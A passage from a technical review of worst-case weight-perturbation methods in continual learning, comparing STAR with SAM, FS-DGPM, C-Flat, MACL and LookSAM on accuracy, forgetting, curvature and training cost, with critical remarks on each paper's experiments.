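| Version | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ alone | 55.36 | 62.97 | 70.48 |
| Random perturbation, all examples | 56.28 | 63.15 | 72.38 |
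| Random perturbation, correct examples only | 56.20 | 66.82 | 72.51 |
| Worst-case perturbation, all examples | 60.83 | 67.03 | 75.11 |
| Worst-case perturbation, correct examples only | 61.76 | 68.06 | 76.52 |

The direction of the perturbation matters most. With 100 images, the random version gained less than one point over DER++, while the worst-case version gained 6.4. The gap was much smaller with 200 images, where the random version reached 66.82% and the worst-case version 68.06%. Filtering out misclassified examples added about one point to the worst-case version, so the derivation's focus on examples the network can still forget matters little in practice.

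This ablation is the most direct test of the worst-case idea, but it puts the random version at a disadvantage. Eskandar and colleagues kept all other settings fixed, including the radius γ and the weight λ, which they had presumably tuned for the full method. A random perturbation of the same length changes the predictions far less than the worst-case one, reaching about 1% of the largest possible KL divergence in the earlier example of 1,000 weights. With λ unchanged, the random regulariser would therefore have almost no effect. A fairer test would tune γ and λ separately for each version. The random version might still do worse, as it did when Wu and colleagues tried random perturbations in AWP, but the gap would probably be smaller.

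The ablation also does not settle why the worst-case version works. The result fits the intended explanation, that STAR finds flatter regions, but it also fits the hypothesis that STAR mainly kicks the weights along sharp directions, since a worst-case perturbation produces larger kicks than a random one of the same length.

Increasing the number of ascent steps to three sometimes raised accuracy slightly, but further steps lowered it. Eskandar and colleagues suspect that their approximation of the gradient gets worse as the search goes on. A possible reason, based on the analysis of that gradient, is that further steps turn δ towards the top eigenvector of F, where the term that should have cancelled is largest.

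They also tried computing the loss on current-task data:

| Data for the STAR loss | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DER++ alone) | 57.52 | 65.07 | 73.05 |
| Buffer | 61.76 | 68.60 | 76.52 |
| Current task | 24.25 | 30.29 | 34.06 |
| Both | 58.88 | 52.55 | 75.48 |

Eskandar and colleagues explain that a loss on current data leaves out the old tasks once the data changes, and that the network's predictions on new images aren't yet worth preserving. That explains why current data brings no benefit, but it doesn't really explain why STAR then falls more than 30 points below DER++, since both rehearse old images in the same way. Bonicelli and colleagues also found that buffered examples worked better for LiDER, but switching to current data lowered their results by only a few points. STAR's approximate gradient may disturb the network far more when it is computed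 on examples that the network is still learning, though nobody has tested this.

### Drift in predictions after training

STAR trains against simulated weight changes, so Eskandar and colleagues tested whether it reduced the effect of the changes that occur during training. For each CIFAR-10 task, they measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the weights at the end of that task and those of weights from later in training, using the task's test images that the network had classified correctly. They repeated the measurement after five ascent steps from the later weights, to approximate the worst nearby point. The divergence was clearly lower with STAR in both cases.

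Measuring the divergence on test images is more informative than measuring it on the buffer, because the network never trained on the test images. The result partly answers the worry that STAR stabilises only the few hundred images it stores. But almost any method that reduces forgetting would also reduce this divergence. The divergence could be smaller because the predictions became less sensitive to the weights or because the weights moved less, and the measurement doesn't separate the two.

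Eskandar and colleagues also plotted the test loss around the weights of plain rehearsal with and without STAR, using the same starting seed, and found a wider region of low loss with STAR. They moved the weights in two random directions, so the plots show average flatness but give little information about the worst direction, which STAR targets.

### When accuracy and forgetting both rise

STAR lowered the forgetting score in 29 of the 36 settings. It rose in the other seven, including all three buffer sizes for plain rehearsal on miniImageNet. With a 1,000-image buffer, forgetting there rose from 63.55 to 69.41 points, and average accuracy rose from 8.37% to 11.83%.

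Both can happen because forgetting measures the drop from a task's best earlier accuracy. A network that learns each new task better has more to lose. Let P be the average best accuracy on the first 19 of the 20 tasks, F the forgetting score and a the final accuracy on the last task. The first 19 tasks end at P − F on average, so average accuracy is

A = (19(P − F) + a)/20.

If the last task's accuracy a is close to P, this gives P ≈ A + 0.95F. The assumption matters little, because a is the accuracy on only one of the twenty tasks. The table applies the formula to miniImageNet with 1,000 images, before and after adding STAR.

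| Base method | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Estimated best accuracy per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rehearsal | 8.4 → 11.8 | 63.6 → 69.4 | 69 → 78 |
| ER-ACE | 18.0 → 21.1 | 29.8 → 26.7 | 46 → 46 |
| DER++ | 18.0 → 22.4 | 63.4 → 36.6 | 78 → 57 |
| X-DER | 23.2 → 24.6 | 48.7 → 27.4 | 69 → 51 |

When STAR was added to plain rehearsal on miniImageNet, the best accuracy per task rose by about nine points and forgetting by about six, so the network ended up slightly better on the old tasks. STAR's objective doesn't explain the higher best accuracy, since it rewards stability and not the learning of new tasks. The gain may be due to a different learning rate from the one used for the copied baseline. Alssum and colleagues found lower forgetting with STAR in all six of their settings with plain rehearsal, so the rise in forgetting on miniImageNet may not be typical.

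The opposite happened with DER++ and X-DER. Forgetting fell by more than 20 points, but the network also did much worse on each task just after learning it, and average accuracy rose by only a few points. This looks like a large loss of plasticity, but it could also reflect a weaker bias towards the newest classes. A network in the class-incremental setting tends to have this bias, which inflates its accuracy on new classes at the expense of older ones. Reducing it would lower both the accuracy just after learning and the forgetting score, even if the network learned just as much. Either way, the forgetting scores make STAR look much more effective on miniImageNet than the accuracies do.

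### A failure on medical scans

Eskandar and colleagues tested STAR only on small images, 32 × 32 pixels for CIFAR and 84 × 84 for miniImageNet. Bonicelli and colleagues also tested LiDER on 224 × 224 bird photographs with a pretrained network, and its average gain was largest there.

Pandey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity*, tested STAR on a much harder problem. A network must mark which parts of a three-dimensional medical scan belong to which organ. It first trains on plentiful scans of 15 structures, then on new structures from other scan collections, with only five labelled examples per class. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1.

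| Method | Base session | After one more session | After two more sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net (a standard segmentation network) alone | 0.700 | 0.076 | 0.057 |
| STAR | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Pandey and colleagues' method | 0.736 | 0.460 | 0.398 |

STAR did worse than using no protection against forgetting. After two further sessions, it had the second-lowest score of 27 existing methods, and 23 of the others also fell below 0.15.

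Part of Pandey and colleagues' method is nearly the reverse of STAR. It adds random noise to the weights of the final classification layer, scaled roughly inversely to each weight's squared gradient, so weights that strongly affect the current loss change less than the others. They criticise STAR for setting the size of its perturbation per layer instead of per weight, and for needing a buffer and extra forward and backward passes.

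They also prove that, under their assumptions, worst-case perturbations raise the loss more than their noise does, because the worst-case rise depends on the largest curvature and not the average. This is true but doesn't show that their method prevents forgetting better. A worst-case search raises the loss on purpose, to find the sharp directions and train against them. Noise that avoids those directions may leave them as sharp as before.

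The comparison deserves considerable caution. Pandey and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, and they re-implemented and adapted every rival method themselves, keeping the original settings. STAR's best radius varied fiftyfold across Eskandar and colleagues' image benchmarks, so a setting from those benchmarks could easily be wrong for medical scans. Pandey and colleagues' method also has other advantages on this benchmark, because it freezes every layer except the last after the base session and replays stored class averages. A convincing test would retune γ and λ on the scans and compare the base method with and without STAR, using the same buffer and frozen layers.

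## Methods that perturb the training loss instead of the predictions

STAR leaves the training loss unchanged and adds a penalty on changes in buffered predictions. Since 2021, researchers have also applied the min-max objective of SAM and AWP directly to L_CL, the loss that a continual-learning method already trains on.

Which tasks this protects depends on the data used to compute L_CL. If L_CL covers only the current task, training should lead to weights that can later change without much harm to that task. If it also covers a rehearsal buffer, the search for the worst-case perturbation also takes into account the loss on old tasks.

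As with SAM, the perturbation also affects how well the network learns each new task, so a gain in average accuracy doesn't show that the network forgets less. It helps to also measure accuracy on each task just after the network learns it, and backward transfer, which is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from just after learning each one to the end of training. Backward transfer is negative when the network forgets.

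### Perturbation with gradient projection

Gradient projection memory (GPM) stores basis vectors for the weight directions that matter to old tasks, and removes the part of each new gradient that lies along them. The network forgets little, but each task leaves fewer directions for the next one. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning*, found that GPM kept the loss on old tasks low but reached the sharpest minima on new ones. Their method, FS-DGPM, loosens the projection and adds a worst-case weight perturbation.

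Each basis vector uᵢ gets an importance mᵢ between 0 and 1. Let P = Σ mᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, which keeps the part of a gradient that lies along the old tasks' directions, weighted by importance. One training step then computes

- δ ← δ + η₁P∇L_new(θ + δ), usually twice, starting from δ = 0;
- θ ← θ − η₃(I − P)∇L_all(θ + δ).

L_new is the loss on the current task, and L_all also includes the loss on buffered examples. Along a direction with importance 1, the search can move the weights freely but the training step can't move them. Along a direction with importance 0.3, the search keeps 30% of its gradient and the training step keeps 70%. The method lowers a direction's importance when the gradients for the new task and for all the data agree along it, and raises it when they conflict. No explicit radius limits δ, so its length depends on the step size η₁ and the number of steps.

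In most of their experiments, the network had a separate classifier for each task, so it was given the task each image belonged to. The table compares FS-DGPM with GPM, and its last column is calculated from the other two scores.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy, GPM → FS-DGPM | Backward transfer | Accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 73.2 → 74.3 | −1.2 → −2.7 | 74.2 → 76.8 |
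| CIFAR-100 by superclass, 20 tasks | 57.3 → 58.8 | −0.4 → −3.0 | 57.7 → 61.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 40 tasks | 67.4 → 70.4 | +1.5 → −2.1 | 66.0 → 72.5 |

FS-DGPM forgets more than GPM on all three benchmarks but performs better overall because it learns new tasks better. It was designed to improve plasticity, which was GPM's weakness. Because the gain comes from learning new tasks, these results provide little evidence on whether worst-case perturbation reduces forgetting.

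The ablation isolates the perturbation's effect better. Adding the perturbation to the loosened projection raised the score from 73.78% to 74.33% on CIFAR-100 and from 56.78% to 58.81% on the superclass version. Deng and colleagues also tried stepping down the gradient instead of up it, which gave 73.74% and 58.18%. A perturbation in the wrong direction therefore produced about two thirds of the gain on the superclass benchmark. The standard deviations were between 0.3 and 0.6 points, so some of these differences may be noise.

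Their simplest experiment is probably the most relevant to STAR. They added the perturbation to plain rehearsal, without projection, and computed it from both current and buffered data. On ten Permuted MNIST tasks, average accuracy rose from 86.16% to 90.44%.

DFGP (2023) built on this method by combining a worst-case perturbation with data augmentation and projection. *Improving Data-aware and Parameter-aware Robustness for Continual Learning* (Xiao and Lyu, 2024) uses the weight perturbation from both earlier methods in its own method, Robust Continual Learning. This method finds the weight perturbation δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, that maximises the sum of three losses on the current task: the ordinary loss, the loss on images blended from two training images, and a loss that spreads out the network's internal features while keeping those of related images close. It then applies GPM's projection to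 the resulting gradient.

Robust Continual Learning reached 75.43% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 71.34% on miniImageNet, compared with 74.12% and 69.88% for DFGP. DFGP already perturbs the weights, so the gain must come from something else. Adding only the feature loss to DFGP gave 75.16% on CIFAR-100, which accounts for most of the improvement. Xiao and Lyu also attacked the trained networks with altered images, much as in the work that led to AWP. Under the strongest attack, accuracy on miniImageNet fell by 12.75 points for their method and by 38.3 points for DFGP.

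### SAM on each task in turn

Mehta and colleagues had argued that pretrained networks forget less because they settle in wider minima. To test whether deliberately seeking such minima would help further, they replaced the ordinary training gradient with SAM's. In the simplest version, the network had no buffer, so SAM's maximisation step covered only the current task's loss, over weight perturbations in a ball of radius ρ (0.05 in all the image experiments). The network received the task identity. The table shows results without and with SAM, averaged over five task orders. The image experiments used a ResNet-18 and the text experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model.

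| Benchmark and starting weights | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, random | 38.9 → 48.9 | 39.1 → 28.5 | 78.0 → 77.5 |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, pretrained | 82.0 → 88.3 | 13.8 → 8.6 | 95.8 → 96.9 |
| Five image datasets, random | 33.7 → 47.6 | 51.5 → 40.6 | 85.2 → 88.2 |
| Five image datasets, pretrained | 57.2 → 70.4 | 38.3 → 25.6 | 95.5 → 96.0 |
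| Five text datasets, pretrained | 64.3 → 66.4 | 16.7 → 13.9 | 77.7 → 77.6 |
| Fifteen text datasets, pretrained | 47.0 → 47.5 | 18.8 → 16.5 | 64.4 → 62.5 |

This is the clearest evidence among these methods that flattening the loss in advance reduces forgetting. On CIFAR-100 with random starting weights, the network learned each task about as well as before and forgot about ten points less, without using any data from earlier tasks.

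The effect is much weaker on text. Accuracy rose by two points on the five text datasets, less than the spread between task orders. On the fifteen text datasets, SAM reduced forgetting but the network learned each task less well, so average accuracy barely changed. Combined with rehearsal, SAM raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.6% to 60.5% with random weights and from 84.4% to 88.4% with pretrained ones. On question-topic tasks with pretrained weights, it lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 89.0%.

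Ordinary training choices can do as well as SAM. With random weights, the "stable" regime of Mirzadeh and colleagues reached 52.9% on CIFAR-100, against 48.9% for SAM, though SAM did better with pretrained weights, at 88.3% against 86.6%. Mehta and colleagues object that the stable regime needed 48 tuning runs for one dataset and that its settings don't carry over to others. SAM's default radius worked in all the image experiments, so it needed no such search.

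### Keeping later training inside the flat region

A flat region helps only as long as the weights stay in it, so Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Create and Find Flatness*, tried to keep them there. While training on a task, their method minimises the highest loss in a ball scaled weight by weight, using the same formula as ASAM. On the next task, it clips each weight after every update to within ρ|θ*ᵢ| of its old value θ*ᵢ. It also adds an EWC-style penalty and rehearses stored examples.

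Clipping doesn't guarantee that the network stays inside the region where training flattens the loss. That region, Σ(δᵢ/θᵢ)² ≤ ρ², limits the total relative change across all the weights, but clipping limits each weight separately. If all n weights reach their limits at once, the total relative change can be √n times larger than the region allows. BERT, the language model in these experiments, has about 110 million weights, so the factor is about 10,000. Clipping may still prevent large changes in individual weights.

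On sequences of five text-classification tasks, the method reached 76.38%, against 74.98% for EWC with rehearsal and 76.94% for training on all the tasks together. Shi and colleagues then removed its parts one after another:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.38 |
| Without clipping | 75.79 |
| Also with random penalty strengths instead of Fisher values | 75.04 |
| Also without the penalty | 74.31 |
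| Also without the worst-case perturbation (plain rehearsal) | 72.63 |

The worst-case perturbation adds 1.7 points to plain rehearsal, the largest single gain in the table, and clipping adds 0.6. As ρ increased, the network at first forgot less and learned new tasks better, but at large values it learned new tasks less well. AWP showed a similar limit.

### C-Flat: penalising steepness as well as height

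SAM's objective depends on the highest loss in the ball, which mixes the depth of a minimum with its curvature. A sharp minimum can therefore win if it is deep enough. Bian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Make Continual Learning Stronger via C-Flat*, consider this a particular risk in continual learning, where a sharp solution for the current task leaves little room for the next one. They call the rise in loss zeroth-order sharpness and add a first-order term, the largest gradient norm in the ball:

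R⁰(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) − L(θ),

R¹(θ) = ρ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ‖∇L(θ + δ)‖.

C-Flat minimises L + R⁰ + λR¹. L is the loss of whichever continual-learning method the user has chosen, including that method's extra terms and its loss on buffered examples, and λ sets the weight of the new term, R¹. The maxima in R⁰ and R¹ can lie at different points in the ball.

Suppose one minimum has loss 0 and curvature 100, and another has loss 0.13 and curvature 1. At a quadratic minimum R⁰ is ½ρ²λmax and R¹ is ρ²λmax. With ρ = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, the objectives are:

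| Minimum | Ordinary loss | SAM: L + R⁰ | C-Flat: L + R⁰ + λR¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Flat | 0.13 | 0.131 | 0.132 |

SAM prefers the sharp minimum by a small margin, and C-Flat prefers the flat one.

However, this example doesn't show that the gradient term adds anything new. At a quadratic minimum both terms are multiples of λmax, so C-Flat has the same objective as SAM with a larger radius of ρ√(1 + 2λ), about 0.059 here.

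The terms differ meaningfully when the loss isn't quadratic inside the ball. Take the rippled loss 0.01 sin²(kx), again with ρ = 0.05. For k = 50 and k = 100, the ripples are narrower than the ball, so the highest loss around a minimum is 0.01 in both cases. SAM's objective is therefore the same at both minima, although the curvature is 50 for k = 50 and 200 for k = 100. R¹ differs, at 0.025 and 0.05 respectively. If real loss surfaces have steep, shallow structure at this scale, the gradient term would reflect it.

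One C-Flat step combines two gradients:

1. Take SAM's ascent step and compute the gradient g₀ there.
2. Compute h = Hg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient and H the Hessian at θ. This vector points in the direction in which the gradient norm grows fastest.
3. Move to θ + ρh/‖h‖ and compute g₁, the gradient of the gradient norm, at that point.
4. Update θ to θ − η(g₀ + λρg₁).

Steps 2 and 3 need Hessian-vector products, which take extra backward passes but don't require the Hessian itself. In the two-weight loss ½(100a² + b²) from earlier, SAM adds (4.98, 0.005) to the ordinary gradient, and C-Flat adds a further λ times (4.99, 0.003). On a quadratic, C-Flat therefore amplifies the correction that SAM already makes. The pseudocode omits the factor ρ in step 4, so for ρ = 0.05 the same λ has twenty times as much effect in the pseudocode as in the formula.

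Bian and colleagues added C-Flat to seven class-incremental methods, including plain rehearsal and several that add new modules to the network for each task. They tested each in six settings on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy rose in 39 of the 42 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in two. The average gain was 0.9 points and the largest 3.0. They averaged accuracy over all stages of training, so their figures aren't comparable with STAR's, which measure accuracy at the end.

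The experiments used one fixed class order and were reported without error bars, so many of the individual gains could be noise. But noise would produce about as many losses as gains, so the small average improvement is probably real.

The evidence that C-Flat improves on SAM is weaker. For plain rehearsal on CIFAR-100, C-Flat gained 2.39% over ordinary training and 1.91% over SAM, which implies that SAM gained only about half a point over ordinary training. C-Flat also stayed ahead of SAM across the radii tested on MEMO, one of the methods that add modules, which suggests that SAM's lower accuracy was not just due to too small a radius. Replacing the original perturbation in FS-DGPM and its variants with C-Flat raised accuracy by 0.35 to 0.79 points, about the size of the standard deviations that Deng and colleagues had measured.

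The curvature measurements are more striking than the accuracies. Bian and colleagues trained MEMO on CIFAR-100 in tasks of ten classes:

| | Ordinary training | With C-Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue, epoch 50 | 67.48 | 28.11 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue, epoch 150 | 21.07 | 6.25 |
| Hessian trace (estimated), epoch 50 | 670.36 | 429.90 |
| Hessian trace (estimated), epoch 150 | 321.36 | 97.36 |
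| Average accuracy | 69.82 | 69.94 |

By the end, C-Flat had cut both measures of curvature to less than a third, but accuracy rose by only 0.12 points. The gain may be small because MEMO freezes the layers that its tasks share. Later training can't move those weights, so flatness there offers little protection. Even so, the result shows that a large drop in curvature doesn't guarantee a useful gain in accuracy.

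As with FS-DGPM, some of C-Flat's benefit comes from learning new classes better. On CIFAR-100 split into tasks of five classes, iCaRL, a rehearsal method, gained 0.8 points on old classes and 2.0 on new ones. PODNet, which also keeps the network's internal features close to their earlier values, gained 1.1 and 2.1. FOSTER, which adds modules and then compresses them, gained more on old classes (2.9 points) than on new ones (1.0). The gains on new classes are unsurprising, since SAM was designed to improve accuracy on new data of the same kind.

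### The worst case over distributions of weights

In *Model Sensitivity Aware Continual Learning* (2024), Wang and Huang argue that a fixed ball of weight perturbations is restrictive, because later updates won't stay inside it, and that it doesn't account for the noise in stochastic gradient descent. They add that SAM treats all weights alike, although some matter far more to old tasks than others.

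Their method, MACL, treats the weights as a random draw. Let V be the present distribution of the weights and U a nearby one. The objective is

min over μ of [ max over U with KL(U, V) ≤ ε of E L_CL(θ) ],

where E averages over weights θ drawn from U, and μ is the mean, which serves as the network's actual weights. The KL divergence here compares distributions over weights, not over predictions as in STAR. L_CL includes both the new task and whatever protects the old ones, such as rehearsal.

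The search over all distributions is intractable, so they restrict both to Gaussians with independent weights. V has mean θ₀ and standard deviation s, and U has mean μ and standard deviation σ, with s and σ set separately for each weight. They also replace the limit ε with a penalty on the KL divergence, with strength α = 1. For a weight whose loss has curvature c, the worst-case spread then satisfies

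1/σ² = 1/s² − c.

With s = 0.05, the worst case puts more noise on sharper weights: a weight of curvature 1 gets σ = 0.0501 and one of curvature 100 gets σ = 0.0577. If the curvature exceeds 1/s², which is 400 here, the equation has no solution and the worst case is unbounded.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Shift the weights uphill: θ′ = θ + ησ²[∇L_CL(θ) − (θ − θ₀)/s²].
2. Add noise: θ″ = θ′ + σζ, where ζ is a standard normal draw.
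3. Update the weights with the gradient at θ″: θ ← θ − β∇L_CL(θ″).

After each task, the method adjusts σ using the average squared gradient of each weight as an estimate of its curvature.

The argument against a fixed ball is weaker than it seems. If U and V have the same standard deviation s, the KL divergence is ‖μ − θ₀‖²/2s², so the limit ε confines the mean to a ball of radius s√(2ε) around θ₀. Letting s differ between weights turns the ball into an ellipsoid, but AWP and ASAM already scale their perturbations by layer or by weight. Only the spread around the mean is new.

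Wang and Huang also prove that the worst-case loss exceeds the average loss by an amount that grows with the variance of the loss across nearby weights, so minimising the worst-case loss should make the network less sensitive to weight changes. The proof assumes that the integral of 1/v(θ) is finite, where v is the density of V. This integral is infinite for a Gaussian, whose density falls to zero far from its mean. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the Gaussians used in the method unless the weights are confined to a bounded region.

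In practice the noise probably affects the loss far more than the uphill shift in step 1 does. The shift changes the loss by about ησ²‖∇L_CL‖², and the noise raises it by about ½σ² times the Hessian trace. MACL uses an η of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. With η = 10⁻⁵, a gradient of length 10 and a trace of 300, the noise has about 150,000 times more effect than the shift. If so, MACL is close to random weight perturbation, which lowers average curvature and not the worst case.

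Their test of η is consistent with this but doesn't settle it. On CIFAR-100 with the task identity given, DER++ reached 75.64% accuracy without MACL, 77.16% with MACL at η = 10⁻⁷ and 77.53% at η = 10⁻⁵, so a hundredfold change in the shift made little difference. η mattered more on Tiny ImageNet, where the gain vanished at η = 3 × 10⁻⁵, perhaps because η also controls how σ changes between tasks. Their figures for η = 0 are identical to those for DER++ alone, so they don't seem to have tested the noise without the shift.

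Adding the method to DER++ still raised class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 36.37% to 39.42% and improved backward transfer from −53.89 to −48.62, averaged over ten runs with 500 stored images. The table compares the gains, in percentage points, with STAR's for the same base methods and buffer size.

| Base method | CIFAR-10: MACL | CIFAR-10: STAR | CIFAR-100: MACL | CIFAR-100: STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
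| Plain rehearsal | 6.0 | 13.0 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| ER-ACE | 1.4 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| DER++ | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The figures come from separate papers with different tuning, so small differences between them are not meaningful. STAR helps plain rehearsal far more than MACL does, and on CIFAR-100 the two are about equal for the stronger base methods. MACL also works without a buffer. Combined with GPM and given the task identity, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.48% to 74.51%. On Tiny ImageNet, MACL did not help plain rehearsal, whose accuracy went from 9.99% to 9.87%.

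In 2026, the methods RAA and SAIM extended worst-case weight perturbation to adapters (small trainable modules attached to a frozen pretrained network) and to model merging (combining the weights of separately trained networks).

### Whether STAR was first

Eskandar and colleagues present STAR as the first method to use worst-case weight perturbation for stability in continual learning, but taken broadly, the claim doesn't hold. In 2021, four years earlier, Deng and colleagues added such a perturbation to plain rehearsal and computed it partly from buffered examples. Mehta and colleagues used SAM specifically to reduce forgetting, and it did, so the broad claim would fail even if one argued that Deng and colleagues' method, FS-DGPM, mainly improved plasticity. Shi and colleagues found flat regions of the loss in advance so that later tasks would do less damage, which is very close to STAR's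 motivation.

All these earlier methods maximise a training loss. STAR's real contribution seems to be that it maximises the change in predictions instead, as virtual adversarial training does for images, and derives that objective from a definition of forgetting.

Nobody has yet isolated the effect of perturbing the predictions instead of the training loss. Eskandar and colleagues did not compare STAR with SAM applied to the same rehearsal loss, so STAR's large gains over plain rehearsal could come from its prediction loss or from worst-case perturbation of any kind. That comparison would need the same buffer and base method, with the radius tuned separately for each version.

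## The cost of the inner maximisation and ways to cut it

Worst-case perturbation slows training because each update needs gradients at more than one point in weight space. The compute is usually measured in gradient evaluations, each of which is one forward and one backward pass over a batch. Ordinary training needs one evaluation per update, SAM needs two, and STAR needs three, two of which use only buffered examples.

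C-Flat takes four gradient evaluations. *A Faster Path to Continual Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid Hessian-vector products. The first two evaluations give the ordinary gradient g and SAM's gradient g′. The difference g′ − g is approximately ρHg/‖g‖, which points in the direction C-Flat needs for its second perturbation, so finding that direction takes no extra evaluation. The third evaluation gives the gradient g₀ at the new perturbed point. The fourth gives the gradient g₁ one further ascent step away, and the difference g₁ − g₀ approximates the gradient of the steepness term.

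The table compares the work per update, assuming that the buffer batch is as large as the new batch.

| Method | Gradient evaluations per update | Work relative to plain rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rehearsal | One on both batches | 1 |
| Plain rehearsal with SAM | Two on both batches | 2 |
| Plain rehearsal with STAR | One on both batches, two more on the buffer batch | 2 |
| Plain rehearsal with C-Flat | Four on both batches | 4 |

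Restricting STAR to the buffer saves only enough computation to offset its extra evaluation, so STAR takes about as much computation as SAM. The evaluations also have to run one after another because each perturbed point depends on the previous gradient. Liu, Mai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that adding processors can't remove this delay, which matters most for large-scale training.

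The extra memory is usually small. To return to θ after the ascent step, training has to store either the original weights or the perturbation, which takes as much memory as a second copy of the weights. For a ResNet-18 with 11.17 million weights at four bytes each, that is about 45 MB. Li and colleagues measured 1.55 GB in total when they trained such a network with C-Flat. Most of the memory goes to the network's intermediate outputs. For a language model with billions of weights, a second copy takes several gigabytes.

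### Measured times

Eskandar and colleagues report training times in minutes, without and with STAR:

| Base method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rehearsal | 47 → 106 | 52 → 77 | 142 → 305 |
| DER++ | 71 → 124 | 76 → 109 | 259 → 372 |
| X-DER | 64 → 107 | 77 → 130 | 241 → 396 |

STAR multiplies training time by 1.4 to 2.3. On CIFAR-10 it adds 43 to 59 minutes regardless of the base method, as one would expect if the extra work depends only on the buffer batch. The ratio is therefore lower for DER++ and X-DER, which take longer to train without STAR.

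The individual ratios are not very reliable. Eskandar and colleagues mark the baselines with the asterisk they use elsewhere for results from other papers. If the times also come from other papers, the table compares runs on different computers. Also, plain rehearsal with STAR took oddly different times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 106 minutes on one and 77 on the other, even though the datasets have the same number of images of the same size and the network, batch size and number of epochs were the same.

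Li and colleagues ran all their methods on the same graphics card, so their speeds are easier to compare. They used EASE, a class-incremental method that trains small adapters on a frozen pretrained vision transformer. Ordinary training processed 166.67 images a second. SAM reached 52.0% of that speed and C-Flat 26.5%, close to the half and the quarter expected from their gradient counts.

### Why one ascent step is the norm

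Each further ascent step adds another gradient evaluation. STAR does about twice the work of plain rehearsal with one step, and would do about three times the work with three. In the ablations, three steps brought at most a slight gain and further steps lowered accuracy, which Eskandar and colleagues attribute to their gradient approximation.

A simpler explanation for the decline may be that the radius was too large. Eskandar and colleagues don't describe how they divided the radius among the steps. If each step had the full length γ‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖, a longer search would also have produced a larger perturbation.

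The same pattern appears with SAM, where the radius is better controlled. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) found that, for an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, 100 ascent steps raised the loss up to ten times as much as one step did. The gap was largest when 1,024 images shared a single perturbation and shrank for smaller groups. Even so, training with ten steps instead of one did not improve test error.

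*1st-Order Magic* (2024) reports that extra steps in the inner maximisation make the final solution sharper. Earlier comparisons measured each network's sharpness with the same number of steps used to train it, so a five-step search found a larger rise in loss than a one-step search. When all networks were measured the same way, those trained with one step on CIFAR-10 were flatter than those trained with two, three or five.

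A better search therefore seems to produce a worse training signal. Chen and Zhou's explanation is that the gradient from the end of a long search is a poor guide for the update at θ. They support this with a two-dimensional test function, because the path of a multi-step search in a real network leaves the plane they could plot. The explanation is plausible, but the test function can't show how often the problem arises in practice. One step also takes the least computation, and no experiment gives a strong reason to use more.

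### Reusing the part of the gradient that changes slowly

Using SAM only on every fifth step saves time but can lose most of SAM's accuracy gain. When Liu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, accuracy was 74.7% with ordinary training, 79.4% with SAM on every step, and 75.7% with SAM on every fifth step.

Their method, LookSAM, keeps some of SAM's correction on the steps in between. It splits SAM's gradient g′ into a part along the ordinary gradient g and a part at right angles to it:

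gᵥ = g′ − (g′ᵀg/‖g‖²) g.

Every step computes the part along g anyway. Liu and colleagues measured how much each part changed over five steps and found that gᵥ changed much more slowly than g′ or the part along g. LookSAM therefore computes gᵥ once every k steps, stores it, and on the other steps updates the weights with

g + α (‖g‖/‖gᵥ‖) gᵥ.

With k = 5, this method takes 1.2 gradient evaluations per step on average. Liu and colleagues report that it matches SAM's accuracy gains with roughly the same compute as ordinary training. *Effective Gradient Sample Size via Variation Estimation for Accelerating Sharpness aware Minimization* (2024) uses a similar split but recomputes the stored part more often when it is changing quickly.

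The rescaling in the formula is questionable because it makes the length of the stored part proportional to the length of g, however large the correction was. For the earlier two-weight loss ½(100a² + b²) at (0.1, 1), g is (10, 1), g′ is about (14.98, 1.005), and gᵥ is (0.049, −0.488), about a twentieth of the length of g. With α = 0.8, LookSAM would stretch gᵥ sixteenfold and update with (10.8, −7.0), which pushes b away from its minimum. Gradients of real networks contain a lot of batch noise, so the part at right angles to g is probably larger relative to g and the distortion smaller.

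Li and colleagues apply the same idea to C-Flat in C-Flat Turbo. The method also stores the component of g₁ − g₀ perpendicular to g₀, which they found changes even more slowly than LookSAM's gᵥ. On most steps, Turbo computes only g and g₀ and reuses the stored components for the rest. The interval k between full computations starts at 5 and grows from task to task, because the corrections fluctuate less in later tasks.

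Storing two vectors takes little memory. It raised total memory use from 1.55 to 1.66 GB for a ResNet-18 and from 2.14 to 2.15 GB for EASE, which has only 1.19 million trainable weights.

On steps that reuse the stored part, Turbo replaces g₁ − g₀ with g₀ plus that part. The true difference doesn't contain the whole of g₀, so Turbo adds an extra λg₀ to the update. With λ = 0.2, this lengthens the step by about a fifth, which could explain some of the difference in accuracy between Turbo and C-Flat.

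### Perturbing only when a running statistic calls for it

Turbo's last saving is a trigger. It keeps running estimates of the mean and spread of ‖g‖² and ‖g₀‖², and applies each correction only when the current value exceeds the mean plus the spread. Li and colleagues added the parts of Turbo one at a time, using EASE on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks:

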